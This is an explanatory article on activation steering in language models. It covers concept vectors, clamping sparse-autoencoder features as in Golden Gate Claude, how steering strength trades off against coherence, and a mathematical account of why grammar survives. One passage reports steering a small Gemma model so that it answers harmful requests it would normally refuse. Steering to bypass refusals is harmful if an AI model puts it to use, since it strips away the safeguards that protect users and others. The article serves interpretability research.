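# Why pushing one internal concept in a language model produces fluent confabulation

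## What does it mean to push a concept inside a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. As the model works through a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular concepts, such as flattery, a landmark or a bug in a program, and can strengthen one of those patterns while the model is writing. This technique is called steering, and pushing a concept means steering with the pattern for that concept.

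Over a range of strengths, a push leaves the model able to write good sentences, but the model brings the concept into answers to unrelated questions and supplies facts and reasons to make it fit. The best-known case is a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into most of its answers for one day in May 2024. Understanding what Anthropic did to it requires a rough picture of how a model gets from a question to its next word.

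### From a question to the next word

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including whatever the model has already written, sensible or not.

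Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer of a transformer, the design that nearly all current models share, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one token position as

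h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention result + feed-forward result

where h is a list of numbers, or vector. In the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, h has 5,376 entries. This running sum is the residual stream. Every token position has its own, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel: each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in.

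After the last layer, the model rescales h and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) calls this final step a linear readout. Information the layers have computed about subject, grammar and tone can affect the next word only through this step.

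Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can change it by adding a vector. A vector added at layer 20, for example, stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. The later layers read the altered total as they would any other, and nothing in the stream marks which part came from outside.

### Concepts as directions

A list of 5,376 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and an arrow from the origin to that point has a direction and a length. Much of the research on how language models work internally assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind the bridge demonstration, call this the linear representation hypothesis. They also assume superposition, which means that a network can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by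 using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has a vast number of such directions, though the concepts they represent interfere with one another a little.

A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and task identity among the properties that researchers have found along roughly straight directions. However, Templeton and colleagues, who find the hypothesis useful in practice, say it "still isn't that tested", and they think it plausible that some concepts occupy curved, higher-dimensional shapes.

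If concepts are directions, the quickest way to find one is to compare averages. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a typical method. A researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about X", where X is the concept word, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token of the prompt. The researcher then does the same for 100 unrelated common nouns, averages the results, and subtracts that average from the recording for X to get a concept vector. Because all the prompts ask for information about a noun in the same format, the subtraction removes most of what they share and leaves what is specific to X. Across the 500 concepts in that study, the vectors were close to perpendicular on average (a mean cosine similarity of 0.032, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), although individual pairs varied a lot.

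The same subtraction works for qualities as well as things. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), whose authors introduced the term "steering vector", extracts vectors for positive and negative sentences in Yelp reviews, then subtracts the mean negative vector from the mean positive one. Adding the result makes the model's text more positive.

A researcher who compares averages has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not require that. It is a second, separate network, which learns to take the activations of the language model apart. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to rewrite each activation vector x as a weighted sum,

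x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f says how active that direction is at the moment. The directions with their activities are the autoencoder's features. Two pressures act during training. One penalises any gap between x and the sum, and the other penalises total activity, which pushes the network to explain each x with as few features as it can. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, mostly by reading the passages on which it is most active.

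The Anthropic group trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The decomposition was far from complete. It accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, and about 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

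### Adding and clamping

With a concept vector v in hand, the simplest push is to add a multiple of it to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Its effect depends on the length of v, which varies between studies, so α values from different papers can't be compared directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the vectors as they come out of the subtraction, with an average length of 4,664 in Gemma 3, and mostly sets α to 4, which shifts the stream by more than 18,000 units. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) scales its vectors to length 1 for most models, so an α of 4 would shift the stream by 4 units. It makes an exception for Gemma 3 because that model's activations are so large.

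Clamping is the method that Anthropic used for the bridge. Instead of adding a fixed amount, the researcher holds one feature of the sparse autoencoder at a fixed value. Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector into the part that the autoencoder reconstructs and the error it leaves over. In the reconstruction they replace the current activity f of the chosen feature with a value c, put the untouched error back, and let the remaining layers run on the result. They do so for every input and at every token position. A line of algebra shows how this relates to adding:

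x′ = x + (c − f)d

Clamping is addition with a strength of c minus f. The push has its full size c where the text has nothing to do with the concept, because f is zero there, and it shrinks as f rises. This keeps the feature from climbing further as the model writes more about the concept. The difference between clamping and adding a fixed amount matters less at extreme settings. If c is ten times the highest value the feature reached on ordinary text, for example, the push varies only between nine and ten times that value.

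Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to set a feature to values beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they were pushing one feature alone, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times its natural maximum, because at around 100 times the model tended to produce nonsense.

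Which kind of vector steers better is less clear than the fame of the bridge example might suggest. The same group took seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked and built difference vectors from only one or two examples each. The difference vectors steered about as well in two cases but were not useful in the other five. However, the group tuned the strengths by hand, and they acknowledge that difference vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

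### Golden Gate Claude

Feature 31164353, one of 34 million in the largest autoencoder, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on the bridge's English name, on descriptions in Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and on photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Nearby features represented related concepts, including Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, according to Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers.

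The label fits the feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that the strongest are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on a forum for AI research, points out that strong activations are rare. By Anthropic's relevance ratings, the median passage on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. The critic estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than a tenth of the activations. This is a serious objection to using the feature as a detector, but a weaker one to the steering experiment, which relies on strong activation, where the label fits well. Even so, a clamp at ten times the maximum is outside the range the researchers had observed, and only the model's behaviour could show whether the label still applied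 there.

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped at ten times its maximum activation, the researchers asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally says it has none because it is an AI model. The clamped model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…"

The paper appeared on 21 May 2024. Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to a model with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement said the model would bring up the bridge in most answers, whether or not it was relevant. If asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would tell of a car that cannot wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say that it looked like the Golden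 Gate Bridge.

The demonstration is good evidence that the phenomenon exists, but it doesn't reliably show how often it occurs or at what strengths. Neither the company nor its users kept systematic counts, and people tend to share the funniest replies. Some users thought the setting was too strong. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* includes a complaint from one user that the model was misreading questions as well as drifting towards the topic; the user wished for a slider. Others had steered models before, and in a comment in the same collection, Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, described the bridge demonstration as "a difference in degree not kind", with an unusually large model and some unusually abstract features.

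Anthropic distinguished its demonstration from two more familiar ways to give a model an obsession, system prompts and fine-tuning. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. An operator could use one to tell the model to pretend to be a bridge, and anyone who could see the whole input could read that instruction. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Steering adds no text to the input and leaves the weights unchanged. It changes only the activations, and only while the intervention runs.

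### Hallucination, confabulation, intrusion, incoherence

False statements from language models are usually called hallucinations, but researchers disagree on what the word means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, all from leading conferences, and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues argue for that definition, under which a hallucination is an incorrect answer that the model gives without any sign of uncertainty.

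Confabulation is a term from clinical neurology and psychology, where it means false accounts that a patient produces to fill a gap in knowledge or memory, with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly, for errors that persist however the question is rephrased, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. That definition fits steering poorly, because Claude 3 Sonnet correctly answers that it has no physical form as soon as the clamp is removed, so the knowledge is there. The broader sense fits better. In that sense, confabulation is a fluent false statement or explanation produced without intent to deceive and without awareness that it is unfounded. The term differs from "hallucination" in what it implies about the speaker. A deliberate lie could pass as a confident error, but it would not be confabulation. Intent and awareness are hard to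 establish for a model, since the text shows only that a statement is fluent and false.

Intrusion is when the pushed concept appears in an answer where it does not belong. Incoherence is output that fails as language or as connected thought, such as endless repetition, jumbled words, or sentences that do not follow from one another.

One answer from the 24 hours of Golden Gate Claude shows how intrusion, confabulation, hallucination and incoherence differ. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Willison reports asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it described as fitting for a pelican "with its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The name is an intrusion but isn't false, because a person may call a pelican anything. The suspension cables are a confabulation, because no pelican has them and the model gives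 them without hedging as a reason for the name. They are also a hallucination under the definition of Kim and colleagues. If the model had claimed instead that pelicans dig burrows, the answer would have contained a hallucination but no intrusion. The answer is not incoherent, as repeating the word "bridge" over and over would have been, because it is grammatical, responds to the request, and gives the sort of reason people give for a pet's name.

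Some answers are harder to classify. Willison also quotes from a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels in which the cook must wipe away any fog and "pour the warm chocolate mixture over the bridge/brick combination". The grammar is perfect and the steps come in the order of a recipe, but whether this still counts as connected thought is debatable. A judge who scores only the quality of the prose will draw the line in a different place from one who asks whether the instructions make sense.

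People can also give wrong answers whose vocabulary and form don't reveal the error. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) had people answer questions even though they didn't know the answers, a procedure psychologists call provoked confabulation. One participant, asked about the rules for an American retirement account, made up a flat 15 per cent tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. The facts were wrong, but every term belonged to the language of financial regulation.

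### Three separate facts

In Golden Gate Claude, the concept comes up where it doesn't belong, the prose stays fluent, and the model invents content to fit the concept. These three effects occur together but need separate explanations.

Each can occur without the others. The advice about the ten dollars is an intrusion, but nothing in it is invented, because a driver can cross the bridge and pay a toll. The love story was requested as fiction, so its car in love doesn't mislead anyone. Ordinary hallucinations are fluent and invented, but they occur without a push. A model pushed too hard may get stuck on the concept and become unable to form a sentence.

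Explaining one of these effects therefore doesn't explain the others. The arithmetic of the residual stream would almost lead us to expect that adding a vector for the bridge makes words about the bridge more probable, and this partly explains the intrusion. It doesn't explain why verbs still agree with their subjects when the activations are so far from anything the model met in training, or where the suspension cables came from. A model with only a surplus of bridge words could have put the name in its list and moved on to the next suggestion, but this one gave the pelican a detail that would justify the name. The same model did something similar when a feature for code errors was turned up, producing a detailed error message for a program that had no error.

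## How hard can a concept be pushed before the text falls apart?

Steering strength largely determines what kind of answer a steered model gives. A weak push has no noticeable effect. A stronger push brings the concept into fluent answers where it doesn't belong, and an even stronger one produces repetition and gibberish. The strengths at which these changes occur vary between models, concept vectors and even prompts, and the range where the concept intrudes but the text stays fluent is narrower than the best-known examples suggest.

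### Anthropic's measurements of 2024

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published a more systematic test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, each steered at nine strengths between −20 and 20, where a negative number subtracts the concept. At each setting, the model took two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

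Accuracy on exam questions held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases so far that the model became unusable. This "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. It applied only to exam knowledge, and within it some features still changed the model's answers to political questions they had no obvious connection with.

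Anthropic listed the weaknesses of its own study. The researchers had picked the range of −20 to 20 arbitrarily, estimated accuracy from only ten samples per question, and looked at 29 features out of millions. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of prose, because a model that brought gender bias into every essay could still choose the right letter in a chemistry question.

The study refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the details of its steering method. If its steering factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in that paper, then the clamp of ten times the maximum that made Claude call itself the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside the sweet spot. In that case, the model was still writing good sentences at a strength that would probably have lowered its exam scores.

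### Curves of strength and output

Later studies scored the text itself. At the weak end, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two sizes of a reasoning model with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts, on prompts that didn't involve those concepts. The pushed concept didn't intrude on the smaller model's text, where its name appeared at most once in 10,000 words, with or without steering. But when the unsteered model read the steered text, its activations moved towards the pushed concept for 36 of the 53 concepts in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. Chance would give about half, so the effect in the smaller model was modest, but the push had changed the text without making the model name the concept.

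*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of the middle and upper parts of the curve. The researchers pushed qualities such as happiness, age and dirtiness in models that produce both text and images. In the text experiments, the model had to describe a day in the city and mention a given object, such as a wooden chair. Another language model acted as judge. It saw the steered and unsteered texts in random order and chose the one that showed more of the quality. The judge's success rate peaked at about 40 per cent of the range of strengths tested, where the text was still about three quarters as fluent as unsteered text. At higher strengths, fluency collapsed. The 40 per cent figure applies only to this study, because the researchers set each range to end just past the point of breakdown. It is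 more informative that the push had its strongest effect after the prose had already got somewhat worse.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar peak over a much wider set of targets. They steered an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. The score for the target behaviour rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined, presumably because incoherent text can't express much. Coherence fell steadily as strength increased and came close to zero at the top of the range. Anthropic's curves had a fairly flat stretch in the middle and these did not, so whether any strength is harmless seems to depend on whether researchers test the model's knowledge or score its prose.

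Models also break down in different ways. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strong pushes made Gemma 3 repeat itself and Qwen 2.5 produce incoherent text with stray Chinese, while a small Gemma 2 model stayed coherent over the same range of strengths. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people's ratings of how comprehensible steered text was varied more at high strengths and depended partly on the prompt. Theory can only partly predict how steering strength will affect the output for a new concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this relationship mathematically, and its prediction for generated text was "more often true than false", with cleaner results for joy than for lying.

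### Coherence under steering and under prompting

Bas and Novak measured an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100 across all trials with steering, compared with about 88 when they told a model in words to adopt the same behaviour. They attribute the gap to more frequent repetition and non sequiturs. This is strong evidence against any general claim that steered models keep writing well.

However, if "all trials" includes the whole sweep of strengths, the figure averages readable answers with ruined ones and is a poor guide to the best setting. It also comes from steering one small model at one layer. Relevance to the question fell as well, from around 80 under prompting to 44.0, but that drop is easier to reconcile with the concept intruding into fluent text. The judge had instructions to mark down digressions and hallucinations, so a well-written answer that digressed to a bridge would have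 scored badly on relevance.

Steering did much worse on some targets than on others. It matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as flattery and deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did far worse than prompting for public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition, which affects how the model speaks, but can't supply knowledge. On this view, a Marie Curie vector may change the style of an answer without adding facts about her life.

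A model with an expert's manner but without the facts would have to make them up, so this explanation would fit confabulation rather well. But the researchers inferred it from scores and did not look for the missing knowledge inside the model. Also, when they tested a range of strengths, stock characters reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower, so part of the difference may come from the strengths used in the comparison with prompting.

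*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that automatically selects features and sets their strengths from a description such as "be funny". The tool was applied to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters while they reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. The table compares the tool with putting the same request in the prompt.

| Model | Method | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
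|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompting | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Steering | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B | Prompting | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Steering | 3.89 | 73% |

The larger model lost much less coherence, which suggests that results from small models overstate the damage in large ones. Losses also depended on the target. Steering the smaller model towards humour reduced its coherence to 1.4 and its accuracy to 32 per cent, while steering it towards concise answers left accuracy at 61 per cent. Across individual answers, coherence and correctness correlated at only about 0.3. Incoherent answers were usually wrong, but coherence was fairly weak evidence that an answer was right.

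### What a coherence score measures

Many studies of steering measure fluency by perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ])

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Jumbled text is hard to predict and gets a high score. Repetition causes trouble, because after the word "bridge" has appeared thirty times in a row the thirty-first is easy to predict. The repetitive output of Gemma 3 in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* got a low perplexity for this reason, and by that measure it looked healthy.

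In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual measures detect a collapse in coherence. They steered two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and chronic-loser ones. Coherence collapsed at high strengths, and it did so sooner and more steeply when they amplified an unusual persona than when they suppressed one. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5 per cent for every persona except one that fabricates information, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relation to coherence in one model and followed it only roughly in the other. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only modestly, and at higher strengths than those at which coherence collapsed.

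This seems to contradict Sprejer and colleagues, who saw MMLU scores fall by 14 to 20 points. The difference may come partly from how each group ran the test. Sprejer and colleagues asked for written reasoning before the answer and counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong. Most of those responses were incoherent, so the accuracy score partly reflected incoherence. When a model only has to produce a letter, a push has few tokens in which to do harm. Likewise, *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its own experiments large strengths are generally acceptable when the model produces a single token, but that the effects build up in longer text.

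Most recent studies use language models to judge coherence, and the judges' instructions differ in ways that affect how confabulation is scored. The judge used by Izawa and colleagues gives 0 to text that isn't valid English, 50 to a somewhat confused, rambling answer, and 100 to one that shows a clear understanding of the question and contains "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". But its instructions also say that an answer that is "completely incorrect could still score 100". A description of a pelican with suspension cables could therefore score high or low, depending on which instruction the judge weights more heavily. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores only fluency, structure and grammar, so the same description would presumably score very high.

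Izawa and colleagues asked a model with a humorous persona how to recycle household items. Without steering, the answer was full of jokes but usable, and it scored 78. With a push towards humour, the answer scored a middling 46. It was still a numbered list of tips in mostly grammatical English, but it included advice to clear out the recycling bin because of what Bruce Willis supposedly does in every film of the 1980s. Like the chocolate-and-brick recipe from Golden Gate Claude, it is hard to class as either coherent or incoherent.

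Human readers agreed with this judge in 91.7 per cent of comparisons, but each comparison paired a text that had scored above 80 with one that had scored between 10 and 30. Nobody checked whether people and the judge agree on the texts in between, where much fluent nonsense is likely to fall. Average scores can also mislead. In the study by Sprejer and colleagues, steered answers from the smaller model covered the whole scale from 1 to 5, so a middling average doesn't mean that the typical answer was half coherent.

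### Which strengths reach the reader

Researchers demonstrating steering naturally pick a strength at which it works. Templeton and colleagues tuned the strength by hand. More recent studies often use explicit rules, which keep garbled text out of the main results. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, for example, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tuned the strength separately for every concept.

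| Study | How the researchers limited strength or scored it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measured social and political effects only between −5 and 5, where exam scores held up |
| Xenos and colleagues | For emotions and personality, reported the strongest effect with fluency and adherence to the prompt both above 85% |
| Herbster and colleagues | Took the setting with the strongest effect that kept at least 90% of normal coherence |
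| Izawa and colleagues | Compared places to steer by the effect achieved while coherence stayed at 80 or more |

These choices are sensible for building a useful tool, but they make the published results a poor sample of what pushing a concept does. A reader who sees only the selected settings will conclude that steered models write well, even though the researchers in effect selected for good writing. Several of these studies also publish the full curves, which clearly show the collapse.

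Selection can't create fluent intrusion where there is none, so the phenomenon is real, but it is unclear how much of the range of possible strengths produces it. Results from the tool that Sprejer and colleagues tested provide some evidence, because software set the strengths and nobody tuned them to the test questions. The larger model stayed fairly coherent on average, while most of the smaller model's answers contained serious lapses of logic.

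A strength that works for one reply may also fail over a longer conversation, and most published examples are single replies. Xenos and colleagues tuned several methods on a single reply and then continued for 20 turns. When the vector was a plain difference of averages, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the pushed concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model got stuck repeating itself.

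### Widening the usable range

Steering at a fixed strength does not adjust to the activations at each token. In 2024, Anthropic suspected that this could produce internal states that are "extreme or 'ungrammatical'" for the model. Researchers have since tried to prevent such states by adapting the strength or improving the vector.

Vogels and colleagues set a limit based on what is normal for the model. They first record activations on prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour. They then measure how far a new activation lies from that cloud of points, with a distance that allows for the cloud being wider in some directions than in others. For each layer and token, the method picks the largest α that satisfies

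distance(h + αv) ≤ d₀.₉₅

where d₀.₉₅ is the distance within which 95 per cent of the recorded activations fall. If no α meets the condition, the method uses the one that comes closest.

They compared this method with one that also adapts its strength but doesn't check whether the result is in the normal range. One task was to make a small Gemma model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The unchecked method almost never turned a refusal into an answer, and its perplexity reached 18.1. One of its responses began as a normal sentence and broke down into repetitions of "here". The method with the limit got an answer in 92 per cent of the cases where the model would otherwise have refused, with a perplexity of 7.9. A fixed strength did just as well on this task, with 93 per cent and a perplexity of 6.9. The limit had a clearer advantage on other tasks, where a fixed strength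 often had little effect.

Whether text falls apart depends on where the push takes the activations as well as on the size of the push. In the same results, the unchecked method used the same average strength, 0.28, on the refusal task and on another task with the same model, but its perplexity on the other task was only 3.9. The tasks differ somewhat in how predictable their text is, but not nearly enough to explain the difference in perplexity.

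Herbster and colleagues leave many tokens alone. Their aim was to restore honesty or compassion in models that had instructions to be dishonest or dismissive. A classifier draws a boundary between activations with the trait and activations without it, and the method pushes only those on the wrong side. In one version the push is

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

where v has length 1, ρ is the activation's position along v, and m is the position of the boundary. An activation just short of the boundary gets a tiny push and a distant one a large push. Fixed-strength steering could restore the traits about as well at its best setting, but it cost more on general capability tests, repeated itself more in long conversations, and deteriorated sharply with small changes of layer or strength. A second version of the adaptive method also lost capability in one case, when neutral text happened to fall near or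 below the honesty boundary and the method pushed it for no good reason.

Steering only some tokens can keep text more fluent, even when those tokens are chosen at random. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), perplexity and repetition in a small Gemma model generally rose with the share of tokens steered, although steering fewer tokens required a stronger push on each.

Other work suggests that the quality of the vector matters. An average difference between two sets of texts picks up everything that differs between them, including topic and style, and steering pushes all of it at once. Xenos and colleagues tested this by building vectors for ten concepts from examples of which about 90 per cent came from a single topic. The average-difference vector then pointed mostly towards that topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46 per cent. The score of their cleaned vector,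 which keeps directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, fell by only 12 per cent. This score combines fluency with relevance and the presence of the concept, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was damage to the prose. Bas and Novak offer a hint about this. For a vegan persona, they found that vectors built from more examples could be pushed harder before quality collapsed.

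Izawa and colleagues steered the three attention heads that contribute most to a persona, instead of the residual stream, where the results of all earlier layers mix. An attention head is a small unit within one attention layer. With coherence held at 80 or above, the average humour score they could reach in one model rose from 18 to 61. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a second model on ordinary activations, which can then move steered activations back towards the normal range.

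In these results, better methods express more of the concept with less damage to the text, so incoherence is probably not an unavoidable result of expressing a concept strongly. The results support two causes, activations that leave their normal range and vectors that carry unwanted content, but they don't show how much each contributes. Several of the methods also push fewer tokens, or push them less, which would reduce damage under almost any explanation.

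It's less certain that they would help as much with a bridge in a pretzel recipe. Herbster and colleagues were returning a model to its normal behaviour, and Izawa and colleagues found that pushes towards unusual behaviour break the text sooner. Xenos and colleagues ran a test closer to the bridge example, in which the model had to work assorted concepts into answers to ordinary requests. The cleaned vector clearly beat other forms of steering, but a plain instruction to include the concept still scored higher in all three models.

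## Why does grammar survive a push that captures the subject?

Steering multiplies the probability of concept words, and at moderate strengths the factor is roughly the same everywhere in a sentence. But the starting probabilities vary widely. "Bridge" has a small but real chance where almost any noun could come next, and a moderate push can make it the most likely word. Its probability starts thousands of times lower where the sentence needs a verb, so the same push leaves it very unlikely. Steering therefore changes what a sentence is about at a much lower strength than it takes to break the grammar.

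This argument holds exactly in a simplified model that can be analysed by hand, but only roughly in real transformers, and only over a limited range of push strengths.

### Steering as multiplication

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau reduce a language model to two tables of numbers with no layers in between. One holds a vector h for every context (the text so far). The other, a matrix W, turns h into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

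Their concept vector v is a difference of averages between contexts with and without the concept. Because W acts linearly,

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

and the push adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the context. Apart from a constant that softmax cancels, this amount is αM(z), where z is the token and

M(z) = average of ln p(z) in contexts with the concept − average of ln p(z) in contexts without it

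M(z) is the log of the ratio between token z's probability in texts with the concept and its probability in texts without it. If a word is 20 times as probable in every context about the bridge as in other contexts, its M is about 3. The word "the" is about equally common in both, so its M is close to 0.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score. Adding αM(z) to a score therefore multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM(z)), after which softmax rescales everything to add up to 1:

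new p(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / [sum over all tokens z′ of p(z′) exp(αM(z′))]

In this formula, the context affects only p(z), the probability before the push, so the multiplier is the same in the middle of a verb phrase as at the start of a list of pet names.

The formula also explains why verbs still agree with their subjects. Two tokens with the same M keep the same probability ratio however strong the push is. If "is" was 30 times as likely as "are" before the push, and the concept favours neither, it is still 30 times as likely afterwards. The push takes probability away from both words in equal proportion and gives it to words about the bridge.

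### A worked example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Let M be 1 for "bridge" and 0 for every other token. In one place in the text, many nouns would fit and "bridge" has a probability of 0.001. In another, the grammar requires a verb and "bridge" has a probability of 0.0000001 (ignoring the verb "to bridge"). The formula gives these probabilities for "bridge":

| Steering strength α | Where a noun is free to vary | Where grammar requires a verb |
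|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.0005% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 47% |

"Bridge" becomes more likely than not at a strength of about 6.9 in the first place and 16.1 in the second. Fluent intrusion occurs between these two thresholds. The width of this range, 9.2, is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the ratio between the two starting probabilities. For a different M, the width is that logarithm divided by M.

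The width therefore depends on how sharply the model separates words that fit from words that don't. A model that gives ungrammatical words even lower probabilities should stay grammatical under a wider range of pushes. This may partly explain why the larger Llama model lost much less coherence than the smaller one in the tests by Sprejer and colleagues, although nobody has tested that explanation.

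The range of strengths that produces text worth reading is narrower than the gap. At a strength of 10, nearly every free noun is "bridge", and the model would write sentences such as "The bridge of the bridge has a bridge", which are grammatical but useless.

Errors also add up over a text. Suppose a passage has 100 places where grammar rules out a noun, and treat them as independent. The chance of at least one misplaced "bridge" is about 20 per cent at a strength of 10 and passes 50 per cent at about 11, well before 16. Intrusion adds up in the same way. At a strength of 4, a passage with 50 free nouns would contain "bridge" two or three times, which a reader would notice if the passage was about pretzels.

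### How probabilities change as the push grows

With only one concept word, the example hides what happens when many words are associated with the concept to different degrees. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most of them become more likely and then less likely again. The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

p(z) × [M(z) − average M]

where the average is over the model's current probabilities. A token gains as long as its M is above the average and loses once it is below. The average itself keeps rising, because the push keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M. A word such as "toll" might gain at first and then lose out to "bridge". Only the tokens with the highest M of all keep gaining at every strength, and only those with the lowest keep losing.

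Tokens outside the concept have an M of zero or less in this model, so the rising average overtakes them first. Their probabilities peak before those of any of the concept's own tokens. Some peak at negative strengths, so they lose probability from the start of a positive push. Between the two sets of peaks is a range of strengths where concept words are still gaining probability and it has not yet collapsed onto one or two of them. The researchers suggest that this range is the "sweet spot" people look for when they tune the strength by hand. Its position depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

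As the push gets stronger, the probability of the pushed concept as a whole rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The probabilities of other concepts eventually fall. The researchers describe a typical one as returning to its unsteered value, but their proof shows it falling to zero.

Another theorem concerns cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small pushes, cross-entropy rises by

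½ α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance measures how much M differs among the tokens the model considers likely. There is no term in α alone, so very small pushes do almost no damage, but in this model no push is free. That conclusion is partly built into the assumptions. If a model predicts its training text perfectly, any change makes its predictions worse, whereas a real model has room for improvement.

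The variance also determines where the damage occurs. In the worked example, a push of 7 raises cross-entropy by about 0.73 where a noun is free to vary, doubling the perplexity there, but by only 0.0001 where grammar requires a verb. The average cross-entropy over a whole text includes both kinds of position, so it can rise substantially even if the grammar is intact.

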